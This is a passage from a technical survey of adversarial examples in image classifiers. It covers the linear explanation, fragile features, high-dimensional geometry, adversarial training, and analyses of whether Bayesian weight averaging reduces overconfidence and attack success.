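$$\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} w^\top\eta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

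and the attacker achieves this by giving each $\eta_i$ the sign of $w_i$.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each input changes by $\varepsilon=0.1$ in either direction. Each change then moves the logit by 0.001. If an attacker chooses the signs so that every change moves the logit the same way, it moves by 10. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.001=0.1$. The attacker's change is therefore 100 times as effective as random noise of the same size, and this factor grows as the square root of the number of inputs. If the logit starts at 5, the probability is 0.993. Random noise typically shifts that probability by about 0.001, while the attacker can lower it to 0.007.

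Real linear classifiers behave this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens, and an attack with $\varepsilon=0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This account also explains why an attack made for one classifier can fool another. Classifiers trained on similar data end up with similar weights, so a change aligned with one classifier's weights is roughly aligned with another's. When a deep network and a simple softmax classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

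On this view, networks are fragile because designers choose nearly linear units, which are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues instead tried a network of radial basis functions, which respond only near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, it was a poor classifier, and deeper versions that resisted attack did not fit the training data. Training on labels alone did not seem to be the problem, because a generative model, which also learns what the images look like, misclassified 97.5% of attacked digits.

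*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around an image. It reported that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems too strong, since many short pieces can still add up to a steady rise in the loss, but the explanation is at least incomplete. The linear explanation also doesn't cover why training spreads the weight over thousands of faint signals. If the classifier above had only 100 weights, each of size 0.1, the sum of its squared weights would be the same, but the attack would move the logit by only 1.

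### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the faint signals really do predict the label. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has done their worst:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[y\,f(x)\bigr]>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]>0$$

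A useful feature that fails the second condition helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can turn it against the classifier.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10 that tested for features that help predict an image's class but that people don't notice. Each training image was changed slightly until a standard network assigned it a randomly chosen class, and was then labelled with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, all images of the same original class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible shapes would get most test images wrong. A network trained on this version still got 43.7% right. The small changes must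 therefore carry information that also helps classify images the network has never seen.

In the reverse experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images then produced a fairly robust classifier. The same loss can therefore produce fragile or robust networks depending on the data, although making these images required a network that was already robust.

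Their theoretical example bears directly on maximum likelihood. It involves two Gaussian classes, and with unlimited data the maximum likelihood estimate equals the true distribution, so how vulnerable the classifier is depends entirely on the data. A small case with numbers makes this clear. Let the classes 1 and −1 be equally common, and let each input consist of two independent measurements. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The true log-odds are

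$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=2x_1+500\,x_2$$

A classifier that uses this formula gets almost every ordinary input right, mostly because of the second measurement. If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.12, a typical input of class 1 moves from (1, 0.1) to (0.88, −0.02). Its log-odds fall from 52 to −8.2, and the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9997. The classifier gets only 21% of attacked inputs right. One that ignored the second measurement would get only 84% of ordinary inputs right, but 81% of attacked ones.

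The weights in this example are the true ones. With unlimited data, the posterior would shrink to that single point, and Bayesian averaging would return the same fragile classifier. So using a point estimate cannot be the only cause of the fragility. The data contain a signal that small changes to an input can disrupt, and the likelihood does not penalize a classifier for relying on it, because the likelihood is computed only on ordinary inputs.

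Fragile features don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. Averaging over plausible networks is most likely to help against these bugs, since other networks need not have the same blind spots.

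### High-dimensional geometry

Even a very accurate classifier can have errors close to almost every input because of the geometry of high-dimensional space. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this on an artificial task, where a classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres an input lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. A PGD attack confined to the surface of the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

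They proved that if any model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error obeys, up to a constant,

$$d\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point one takes as the pole. Even if all the errors sit in a small cap around one pole, the edge of the cap is near the equator and therefore near almost everything. In 500 dimensions an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives about 0.23. Making the classifier 100,000 times more accurate only a little more than doubles the distance.

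The theorem holds for any model, including a Bayesian average, so averaging could make predictions much more robust on this task only by reducing errors. The errors also lie on the sphere itself, where the data are, which weakens the hope that adversarial examples fall outside the data, where plausible networks should disagree. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the same objection for images, citing earlier work that found adversarial examples among realistic inputs.

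One of the experiments does suggest that maximizing the likelihood can produce adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues started a simpler network at a solution with no errors anywhere on either sphere, then trained it further with cross-entropy. The average test loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples. Very rare errors hardly affect the average, so training reduced the loss by slightly improving the probabilities elsewhere, even though this introduced such errors.

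At a given error rate, networks have more room to become robust on real images than on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST and lay an average distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. Geometry alone would allow a network with this error rate to be several times more robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

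### Too few data or parameters

A robust classifier may also need more data than an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two spherical Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, with the noise set so that a single example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. To resist changes of up to $\varepsilon$ in each input, any learning algorithm needs at least

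$$n\;\ge\;c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

examples, where $c$ is a constant. With fewer, it does hardly better under attack than someone who gives the same answer every time.

The theorem also applies to Bayesian methods. It assumes that the true class mean is drawn from a Gaussian prior, and it holds for every rule that turns data into a classifier, so even someone who knew that prior and computed the exact posterior would need this many examples.

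Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. It fitted the training images even under attack but, as expected, did much worse on test images, where its accuracy was 47% under attack and 87% without one. On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was small. They explain the difference with a second model, in which the input values are binary, much like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. In this model, a classifier that first rounds each input value to one of two values needs no more data for robustness than for accuracy, so the amount of data required depends partly on the architecture.

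Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, counted parameters instead. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. For $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions, with noisy labels and suitably spread-out inputs, any function with $p$ parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise warrants must satisfy

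$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ training examples, but a smooth fit takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the effective dimension of the data. MNIST has 60,000 images, and Bubeck and Sellke estimate its effective dimension at 15 to 150, which gives one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, networks became robust at between 200,000 and three million parameters. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the robust networks of the time had. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, partly because their theorem concerns training error and a different measure of distance.

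Later work removed some of the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker bound for any data within a bounded space. They also showed that if the number of examples grows fast enough with the dimension, no fit is smooth, however many parameters it has. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), others have extended the law to common classification losses. All these results give only necessary conditions for smoothness, so a network with enough parameters can still be fragile.

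The law also implies that maximum likelihood is partly responsible for this fragility, because the law applies only to models that fit noisy labels too closely, and likelihood training pushes large networks to do that. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law might not apply if training stopped earlier. Fitting noise too closely may therefore contribute to both overconfidence and fragility, and a method that did so less might reduce both.

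### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent explanations mostly involve architecture and how networks represent what they learn. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition, so it remains unclear whether superposition makes real networks fragile or something else causes both.

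*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that adversarial examples arise because machine perceptual manifolds, roughly the sets of inputs that a network classifies as a given thing, have far too many dimensions. It argues that removing adversarial examples would require reducing that number. This explanation is geometric, like the one based on spheres, but it concerns the trained network's sets of inputs more than the data.

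Other researchers have asked whether fragility depends on training at all. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a broader claim in its title. If untrained networks are already fragile, maximum likelihood can't be the only cause. It may still be at fault for not removing the fragility, since a likelihood computed on ordinary inputs doesn't measure how the network behaves on inputs close to them.

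### Adversarial training

The most direct remedy is to put the attack into the training objective. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(w,x+\delta,y)\Bigr]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. In practice the trainer does both, running PGD on a batch of images and then updating the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The trainer runs a new attack on the updated network for each batch, so the network can't just memorise a fixed set of altered images.

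Goodfellow and colleagues included adversarial examples from the one-step attack, FGSM, in training. On MNIST, this reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate near 90%, as the linear calculation would suggest, because random noise hardly moves the logit. Mądry and colleagues later replaced the single step with PGD and reported robust accuracies of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. They also found that resisting strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying ordinary images.

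Most other defences of that period failed. They included changing the architecture, adding penalties to the loss, distilling a large network into a small one and detecting attacked images statistically. Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that others had already broken many of these. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker, so the usual attack fails, but the adversarial examples remain. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss at the worst points the attack can find. If the loss is low for every allowed change, no attack within the bound can succeed. PGD can't prove that the loss is low everywhere, but Mądry and colleagues' many restarts suggested that it usually finds a loss close to the maximum.

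Adversarial training still uses cross-entropy and produces a single set of weights. Its success shows that such a point estimate can be much more robust than one from ordinary training if the loss covers the inputs an attacker would choose. Ilyas and colleagues compare the method to imposing a prior on features, because it makes the classifier rely less on fragile ones.

### What robustness costs

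Giving up fragile features lowers accuracy, as the two measurements above illustrate. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with an ordinary network that classifies 99.44% of unaltered images correctly. At the 8/255 bound, the robust networks scored between 82% and 94% on unaltered images, and between 27% and 64% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The loss remained substantial when each robust network was compared with an ordinary one of the same architecture. This loss may be avoidable, because Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Training with standard loss functions on that distribution instead produces a classifier that is equally accurate but fragile.

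Robust accuracy has improved slowly, and the gains have required a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against a previous best of 71%. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they trained on 300 million synthetic ones, which fits the view that robustness needs more data. Finding the attacks during training made each step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists this network first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10.

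Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes, fitted curves to the results and predicted that the method's robust accuracy would level off near 90% as networks and datasets grew. In a small study they ran, people did no better on these images. Roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looks like its original label, so a network could score 100% only by agreeing with labels that people reject. They estimated that reaching the human level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

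Larger vision models have the same problem. On ImageNet, where tests usually allow a smaller change per pixel, *VanillaBench* records 62.12% robust accuracy for a large transformer that classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly. For language models and models that combine text with images, the first obstacle is cost, since even ordinary training is very expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several papers that doubt whether such models can be made robust at all, and they consider the failure on a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 a reason for concern. Size and better ordinary accuracy have not been enough so far, though none of this proves that large models must stay fragile.

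### Calibrated and still fooled

Calibration is an average over ordinary inputs, so it can miss errors at nearby points that would never turn up by chance. The classifier with two measurements uses the true probabilities, so it is perfectly calibrated on ordinary inputs. An attacker can still fool it on most of them, and can make it nearly certain of the wrong class.

The network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on spheres is a similar case. Its cross-entropy on fresh points fell below $10^{-9}$. A network with a loss that low must be right and nearly certain on almost every point, so its calibration error can't be more than a few billionths. Yet the nearest misclassified point was still only about 0.18 away from a typical point.

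Conversely, temperature scaling can take calibration from good to terrible without changing robust accuracy, because the predicted labels stay the same at every temperature, even on attacked images. An adversarially trained network could keep its 74% accuracy while assigning 99.9% confidence to every answer.

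## The case that averaging over weights cures both failures

Overconfidence and adversarial fragility can occur separately, but they may share a cause. People who think so blame the reliance on a point estimate, a single set of weights, which hides how much other well-fitting networks would disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, call this missing uncertainty "the primary cause" of the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues found far from the training data. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, describe Bayesian models as "inherently robust" because they average over uncertain weights, although their own experiments did not support this.

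### What exact averaging guarantees

Suppose the prior is right, meaning that the true weights $w$ come from it and each label is drawn from the probabilities that $w$ gives. Then, given the training data $\mathcal D$, the probability that a new input $x$ has label 1 is exactly the Bayesian model average. The label is therefore 1 in 80% of the cases where this average is 0.8, which is perfect calibration. This holds for any sample size and for each input separately, so it also holds under covariate shift. Maximum likelihood has no such guarantee. Bai and colleagues' logistic regression was overconfident even though the model was correct.

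The same reasoning applies to inputs that an attacker chooses. If the attacker knows the training data and the model, but nothing more about the true weights, the altered input can be treated like any other $x$. When the average gives a label a probability of 0.99, that label is still right 99 times in 100, so an attacker could lower the model's confidence but could rarely get it to assign high probability to a wrong label.

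However, the guarantee concerns the label that the true weights assign to the altered input, whereas a robustness test assumes that the altered input keeps its original label. In the earlier example with two measurements, the classifier used the true weights and, after the attack, gave a probability of 0.9997 to the class that the test counts as wrong. Almost every input at that point in the data distribution does belong to that class, so the guarantee holds even though the attack succeeds. Exact averaging protects against attacks only if the prior also reflects the fact that small changes don't change the label.

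### MacKay's approximation

To see how much confidence averaging removes, suppose there are two classes and the logits that plausible networks give an input follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The averaged probability is the integral of the sigmoid $\sigma(a)$ over this distribution. This integral has no closed form. Kristiadi and colleagues credit the standard approximation to Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen (1990) and to David MacKay (1992). It is usually named after MacKay.

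It starts by replacing $\sigma(a)$ with $\Phi(\lambda a)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The two curves have the same slope at zero if $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}=1/4$, which gives $\lambda^2=\pi/8$. Now $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ falls below $\lambda a$, so its average over $a$ is the probability that $Z-\lambda a$ is negative. This difference is Gaussian with mean $-\lambda m$ and variance $1+\lambda^2 v$, and therefore

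$$\int\Phi(\lambda a)\,\mathcal N(a\mid m,v)\,da=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda m}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2 v}}\right)$$

Turning $\Phi$ back into a sigmoid gives

$$p(y=1\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

With $m=4$ and no variance, the confidence is 0.98. With $m=4$ and $v=9$, the square root is 2.13, the logit shrinks to 1.88 and the confidence falls to 0.87. If two networks have logits 1 and 7, their mean logit is still 4, but their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.999, which average 0.87. The average is below 0.98 because the sigmoid is almost flat at high logits, so raising the logit from 4 to 7 adds only about 0.02 to the probability, while lowering it from 4 to 1 subtracts 0.25.

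The formula amounts to temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input, whereas ordinary temperature scaling uses one temperature for all inputs. The more the plausible networks disagree about an input, the larger $v$ is and the further the prediction moves towards one half. If they agree, $v$ is small and the prediction hardly changes.

The divisor is always positive, so the averaged prediction favours the same class as the mean logit. Kristiadi and colleagues count this as an advantage. If the Gaussian is centred on a trained network, and the network is treated as linear in its weights, averaging leaves its accuracy unchanged. But it also leaves robust accuracy unchanged, because any attack that flips the trained network's answer flips the averaged answer too. This kind of averaging can only make the mistakes less confident, and preventing them would require changing the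 mean logit.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues showed that the logits of a ReLU network keep growing as one scales up the input. Kristiadi and colleagues' argument is that the spread of the logits grows just as fast. Suppose only the last layer is uncertain. The rest of the network turns an input into features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer computes $w^\top\phi(x)$, where $w$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The logit then has mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. When the scaled input $\delta x$ has entered its final linear region, the features grow roughly as $\delta u$ for some fixed vector $u$, and the logit in MacKay's formula becomes

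$$\frac{\delta\,\mu^\top u}{\sqrt{1+\pi\,\delta^2\,u^\top\Sigma u/8}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\mu^\top u}{\sqrt{\pi\,u^\top\Sigma u/8}}$$

The factor $\delta$ cancels, so the logit tends to a finite limit and the confidence to a limit below 1. The limiting logit has absolute value at most $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. Kristiadi and colleagues proved a similar bound for uncertainty in all layers. They say it suffices to be "a bit Bayesian", because uncertainty in the last layer is enough to bound the confidence.

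Take a single weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a feature equal to $\delta$. At $\delta=10$ the point estimate has a confidence of 0.99995. The averaged confidence is 0.83, and it stays at 0.83 however large $\delta$ becomes, even though there are no data that far out. At large $\delta$, each sampled network gives one class a probability near 1, and the sign of its weight determines which class. A Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is positive 84% of the time, so 84% of the networks predict the same class and the exact average tends to 0.84, which the approximation puts at 0.83. Increasing $\delta$ further moves each network's probabilities closer to 0 and 1 but doesn't change how many networks predict each class. The average would tend to one half only if the weight were equally likely to be positive or negative.

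The limit can also be very close to 1, such as 0.998 when the standard deviation is 0.25 instead of 1. More training data usually narrows the posterior, so it can bring the overconfidence back. The theorem also does not depend on Bayes' rule. It holds for any Gaussian over the weights, and Kristiadi and colleagues state that this need not be a posterior. Adding arbitrary Gaussian noise to the last layer would give a bound of the same form.

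Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig later addressed this limit in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They attribute it to the network's finite number of features, which makes the variance grow only as the square of the distance from the data. With infinitely many ReLU features, the variance grows as the cube, so the logit's standard deviation grows faster than its mean and the confidence tends to one half. In the example with one weight, a variance of $\delta^3$ would reduce the confidence to 0.54 at $\delta=100$. The method adds these features to an already trained Bayesian network with little extra computation and without affecting its predictions near the data.

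In their experiments with the original method, Kristiadi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, either on the last layer or on all layers. They compared average confidence on ordinary test images, on images of an unfamiliar kind, and on random noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000:

| Training data and test input | Point estimate | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers |
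|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test images | 97.1% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 62.5% | 54.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10, scaled noise | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| MNIST, test images | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% |
| MNIST, scaled noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer method brought the confidence on noise close to 10%, which is what an even spread over ten classes would give. It also added little computing time. Predictions for the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the all-layer method in the table. But on MNIST, the method left the confidence on noise at 99.9%. The theorem covers only two classes, so it does not rule this out.

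Lowering a network's confidence does not always improve its calibration. When Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-10 classes that are hard to tell apart, its average confidence on ordinary test images was 96.3%. Temperature scaling lowered this to 90.5%, and the last-layer Laplace method lowered it to 76.4%. Temperature scaling fits confidence to held-out labels, so the average confidence it gives should be close to the network's accuracy. This suggests that the Laplace method made the network underconfident by about 14 percentage points.

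The cause is probably how they set the width of the prior. A wider prior lowers confidence everywhere, so they chose one that kept confidence high on held-out images but low on random noise. The comparison therefore favours their method, because they tuned it partly on unscaled noise, whereas temperature scaling used only held-out images. They explain that held-out images alone would not have been enough, because those images all lie close to the training data. The researcher therefore has to choose how uncertain the network should be far from the training data, because the data do not determine it.

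### An idealised network without adversarial examples

The most ambitious claim about adversarial examples comes from Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. They consider a two-class model whose output changes continuously with the input. They call a prediction confident if it gives one class a probability above $1-\epsilon$, and suggest $\epsilon=0.1$.

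Gal and Smith define two kinds of adversarial example. One is an input far from the training data that the model still classifies confidently, such as a meaningless pattern. The other is a confidently classified input, changed slightly so that the model confidently chooses the other class. This definition is narrower than the one used to measure robust accuracy. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.45, the answer is wrong and robust accuracy falls, but Gal and Smith would not call the altered input adversarial.

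Their theorem has two conditions. First, the architecture must be invariant to every transformation that leaves the label distribution unchanged, so that shifting a digit slightly, for example, doesn't change the output. Second, each network in the average must fit the training labels with complete certainty. Each network then also classifies every transformed copy of a training image correctly, so the proof can treat all these copies as training data.

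The second condition is about uncertainty. Around each training point, or transformed copy, there is a small ball in which the averaged prediction is still confident. Outside all the balls, the epistemic uncertainty must be high:

$$\mathcal I(y;w)>\mathcal H(\epsilon)$$

where $\mathcal H(\epsilon)$ is the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ it is 0.33, and the maximum for two classes is 0.69.

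The proof uses the continuity of the averaged prediction, which is certain and correct at each training point and so remains confident and correct in some ball around that point. Outside the balls, the mutual information exceeds $\mathcal H(\epsilon)$. The total entropy of the prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so neither class can have a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The model is therefore correct on every input inside a ball and not confident on any input outside, so no input is an adversarial example.

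Gal and Smith show that a network meeting the conditions has no adversarial examples, but they point out that they have not shown that any such network exists.

### How much the second condition assumes

The second condition assumes most of the conclusion. It requires that the model never be confident outside the balls, so the proof only has to show that the model is right inside them, which follows from continuity.

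No continuous model can satisfy this condition as literally stated. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the probability of the correct class is above 0.9 everywhere inside a ball, so by continuity it is at least 0.9 at the edge. But the edge counts as outside the ball, where the condition requires a probability below 0.9. The proof still works if we define the balls by a probability above 0.8 and keep the stricter threshold outside them.

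The condition on the posterior is harder to meet. To produce a mutual information of 0.33 with two classes, at least a tenth of the posterior must disagree with the rest at every point outside the balls, and more if the individual networks are not completely certain of their answers. Evidence on transfer makes this doubtful, since separately trained networks often make the same mistakes on the same altered images. Kristiadi and colleagues' limit is another reason for doubt. With one weight of posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, almost all the networks agree arbitrarily far from the data, so their average is confident there. Gal and Smith acknowledge that the uncertainty of some architectures increases too slowly, or not at all.

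Small balls make the condition easier to satisfy, but they can leave the model unsure about every input that doesn't almost match a training example. Its coverage, the share of valid inputs it classifies confidently, could then be too low for the model to be useful. The surfaces of Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres are only 0.3 apart, so a ball with a radius above 0.3 would contain points of the wrong class. Even with their 50 million training points, a typical new point on the inner sphere is about 1.2 away from the nearest training point. Without further help, the model would be unsure about practically every new point.

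The invariances are meant to solve this problem. If rotating the input does not change the network's output, one training point on each sphere is enough to cover both spheres. Gal and Smith argue that a Bayesian network with this invariance would have no adversarial examples on or off the spheres. Without it, a Bayesian network would avoid adversarial examples only by being uncertain almost everywhere.

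Nobody can write down every transformation for photographs of cats, and Gal and Smith concede that this is very difficult for real data. They propose measuring coverage instead, arguing that a network must have captured enough of the invariances if it classifies new test images correctly and with low uncertainty. This is reasonable for ordinary images, but there is no comparable test for the second condition, which has to hold at every point an attacker might try. The theorem also isn't specific to Bayesian methods. Gal and Smith note that a nearest-neighbour classifier can satisfy both conditions if it compares features that have the right invariances built in and abstains when the closest training example is too far away. Averaging over weights is one way to find out where to abstain, and experiments have to show how well it works.

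### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on synthetic digits

To test whether uncertainty rises away from the data, Gal and Smith needed images whose probability they could calculate. They trained a network to compress each MNIST digit to two numbers and reconstruct the image from them. They defined a known distribution over these two numbers for the digits 0, 1 and 4, drew 5,000 samples and turned them into images. When they attacked an ordinary network trained on this set, the altered images became improbable under the known distribution, though they still looked like the originals. A Bayesian network sampled by HMC was more uncertain about less probable images, as the theorem requires.

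They then attacked both networks with the momentum iterative method, which takes repeated gradient steps and had won a competition for attacks in 2017. As a control, they added random noise of the same size:

| Bound and network | Attack success | Noise success | Average entropy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, HMC | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.1, ordinary | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 0.2, HMC | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
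| 0.2, ordinary | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At the larger bound, the attack fooled the ordinary network on almost every image, and the low entropy of the network's predictions shows that it was nearly certain of its wrong answers. The HMC network made fewer mistakes and was much less certain. The attack was only slightly more effective against the HMC network than random noise was.

The HMC network was less stable than the ordinary network in the control, where random noise changed its answers three times as often at the smaller bound and more than seven times as often at the larger one. The images were also an easy case for the theory, because they all come from a two-dimensional surface, so nearly every direction an attacker can take leads away from the data. The attack may also have been weak, because Gal and Smith drew a new network from the HMC samples for every gradient step, and the gradient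 of one sampled network only roughly approximates that of the average. Other researchers have since re-evaluated reported robustness of this kind with stronger attacks.

Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation than HMC, did worse. Gal and Smith tested it on ordinary MNIST and found holes, regions far from the data where its uncertainty dropped to zero but HMC's did not. They searched for these holes without using gradients and produced meaningless images that the dropout network classified with a probability above 0.9. The search succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a gradient attack, although they tried only 15 images. Averaging several dropout networks closed some of the holes. Gal and Smith concluded that Bayesian networks need better inference.

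### Gradients that cancel

Averaging may also weaken attacks that follow a gradient, such as FGSM and PGD. Against a Bayesian network, these attacks have to use the gradient of the average over networks. If the gradients of different networks point in opposite directions, they may cancel, leaving little or no gradient to follow.

Suppose every input has two coordinates, but the second is zero throughout the training data. Consider networks with logit $4x_1+c\,x_2$. The data don't constrain $c$, because it always multiplies zero, so its posterior is the same as its prior, say a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 30. A network with $c=50$ gives the input $(1,0)$ a logit of 4, but an attacker who lowers the second coordinate by 0.1 reduces the logit to −1 and changes the predicted class. If the attacker can move that coordinate by 0.1 in either direction, about 18% of networks sampled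 from the posterior are vulnerable.

In this example, averaging cures the fragility of the individual networks and lowers confidence where it should. Positive and negative values of $c$ are equally likely, so the mean logit stays at 4 wherever the attacker moves the second coordinate. A change of 0.1 raises the variance of the logit from 0 to 9, which by MacKay's formula lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.87. Larger changes move the confidence closer to one half but never below it.

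Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to neural networks in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. This is plausible for images, since most combinations of pixels don't form a recognisable picture. They also assume an infinitely wide network, unlimited training data, and a prior flat enough not to favour one perfect fit over another. Under these assumptions, every network in the posterior fits the labels exactly everywhere on the surface, so their outputs can differ only off it.

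Let $v$ be the gradient of one such network's output at a data point, in the directions that lead off the surface. Carbone and colleagues showed that another network has the same output everywhere on the surface but the off-surface gradient $-v$ at that point. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under a flat prior they have the same posterior density, and these gradients cancel in the average.

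Their proof has a gap. For the average to vanish, all the networks with gradient $v$ must together have as much posterior probability as all those with $-v$, and two individual networks having equal density doesn't guarantee this. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) therefore call the earlier claim a conjecture, and prove a version of it, in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*.

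Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide network with independent Gaussian priors on its weights behaves like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions for which many calculations have exact answers. After training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, its mean prediction is a weighted sum of similarities $K(x,x_i)$ between the new input and the training inputs. Suppose the similarity depends only on the inner product, so that $K(x,x_i)=g(x^\top x_i)$. The slope of the mean in a direction $v$ is then

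$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,g'(x^\top x_i)\,v^\top x_i$$

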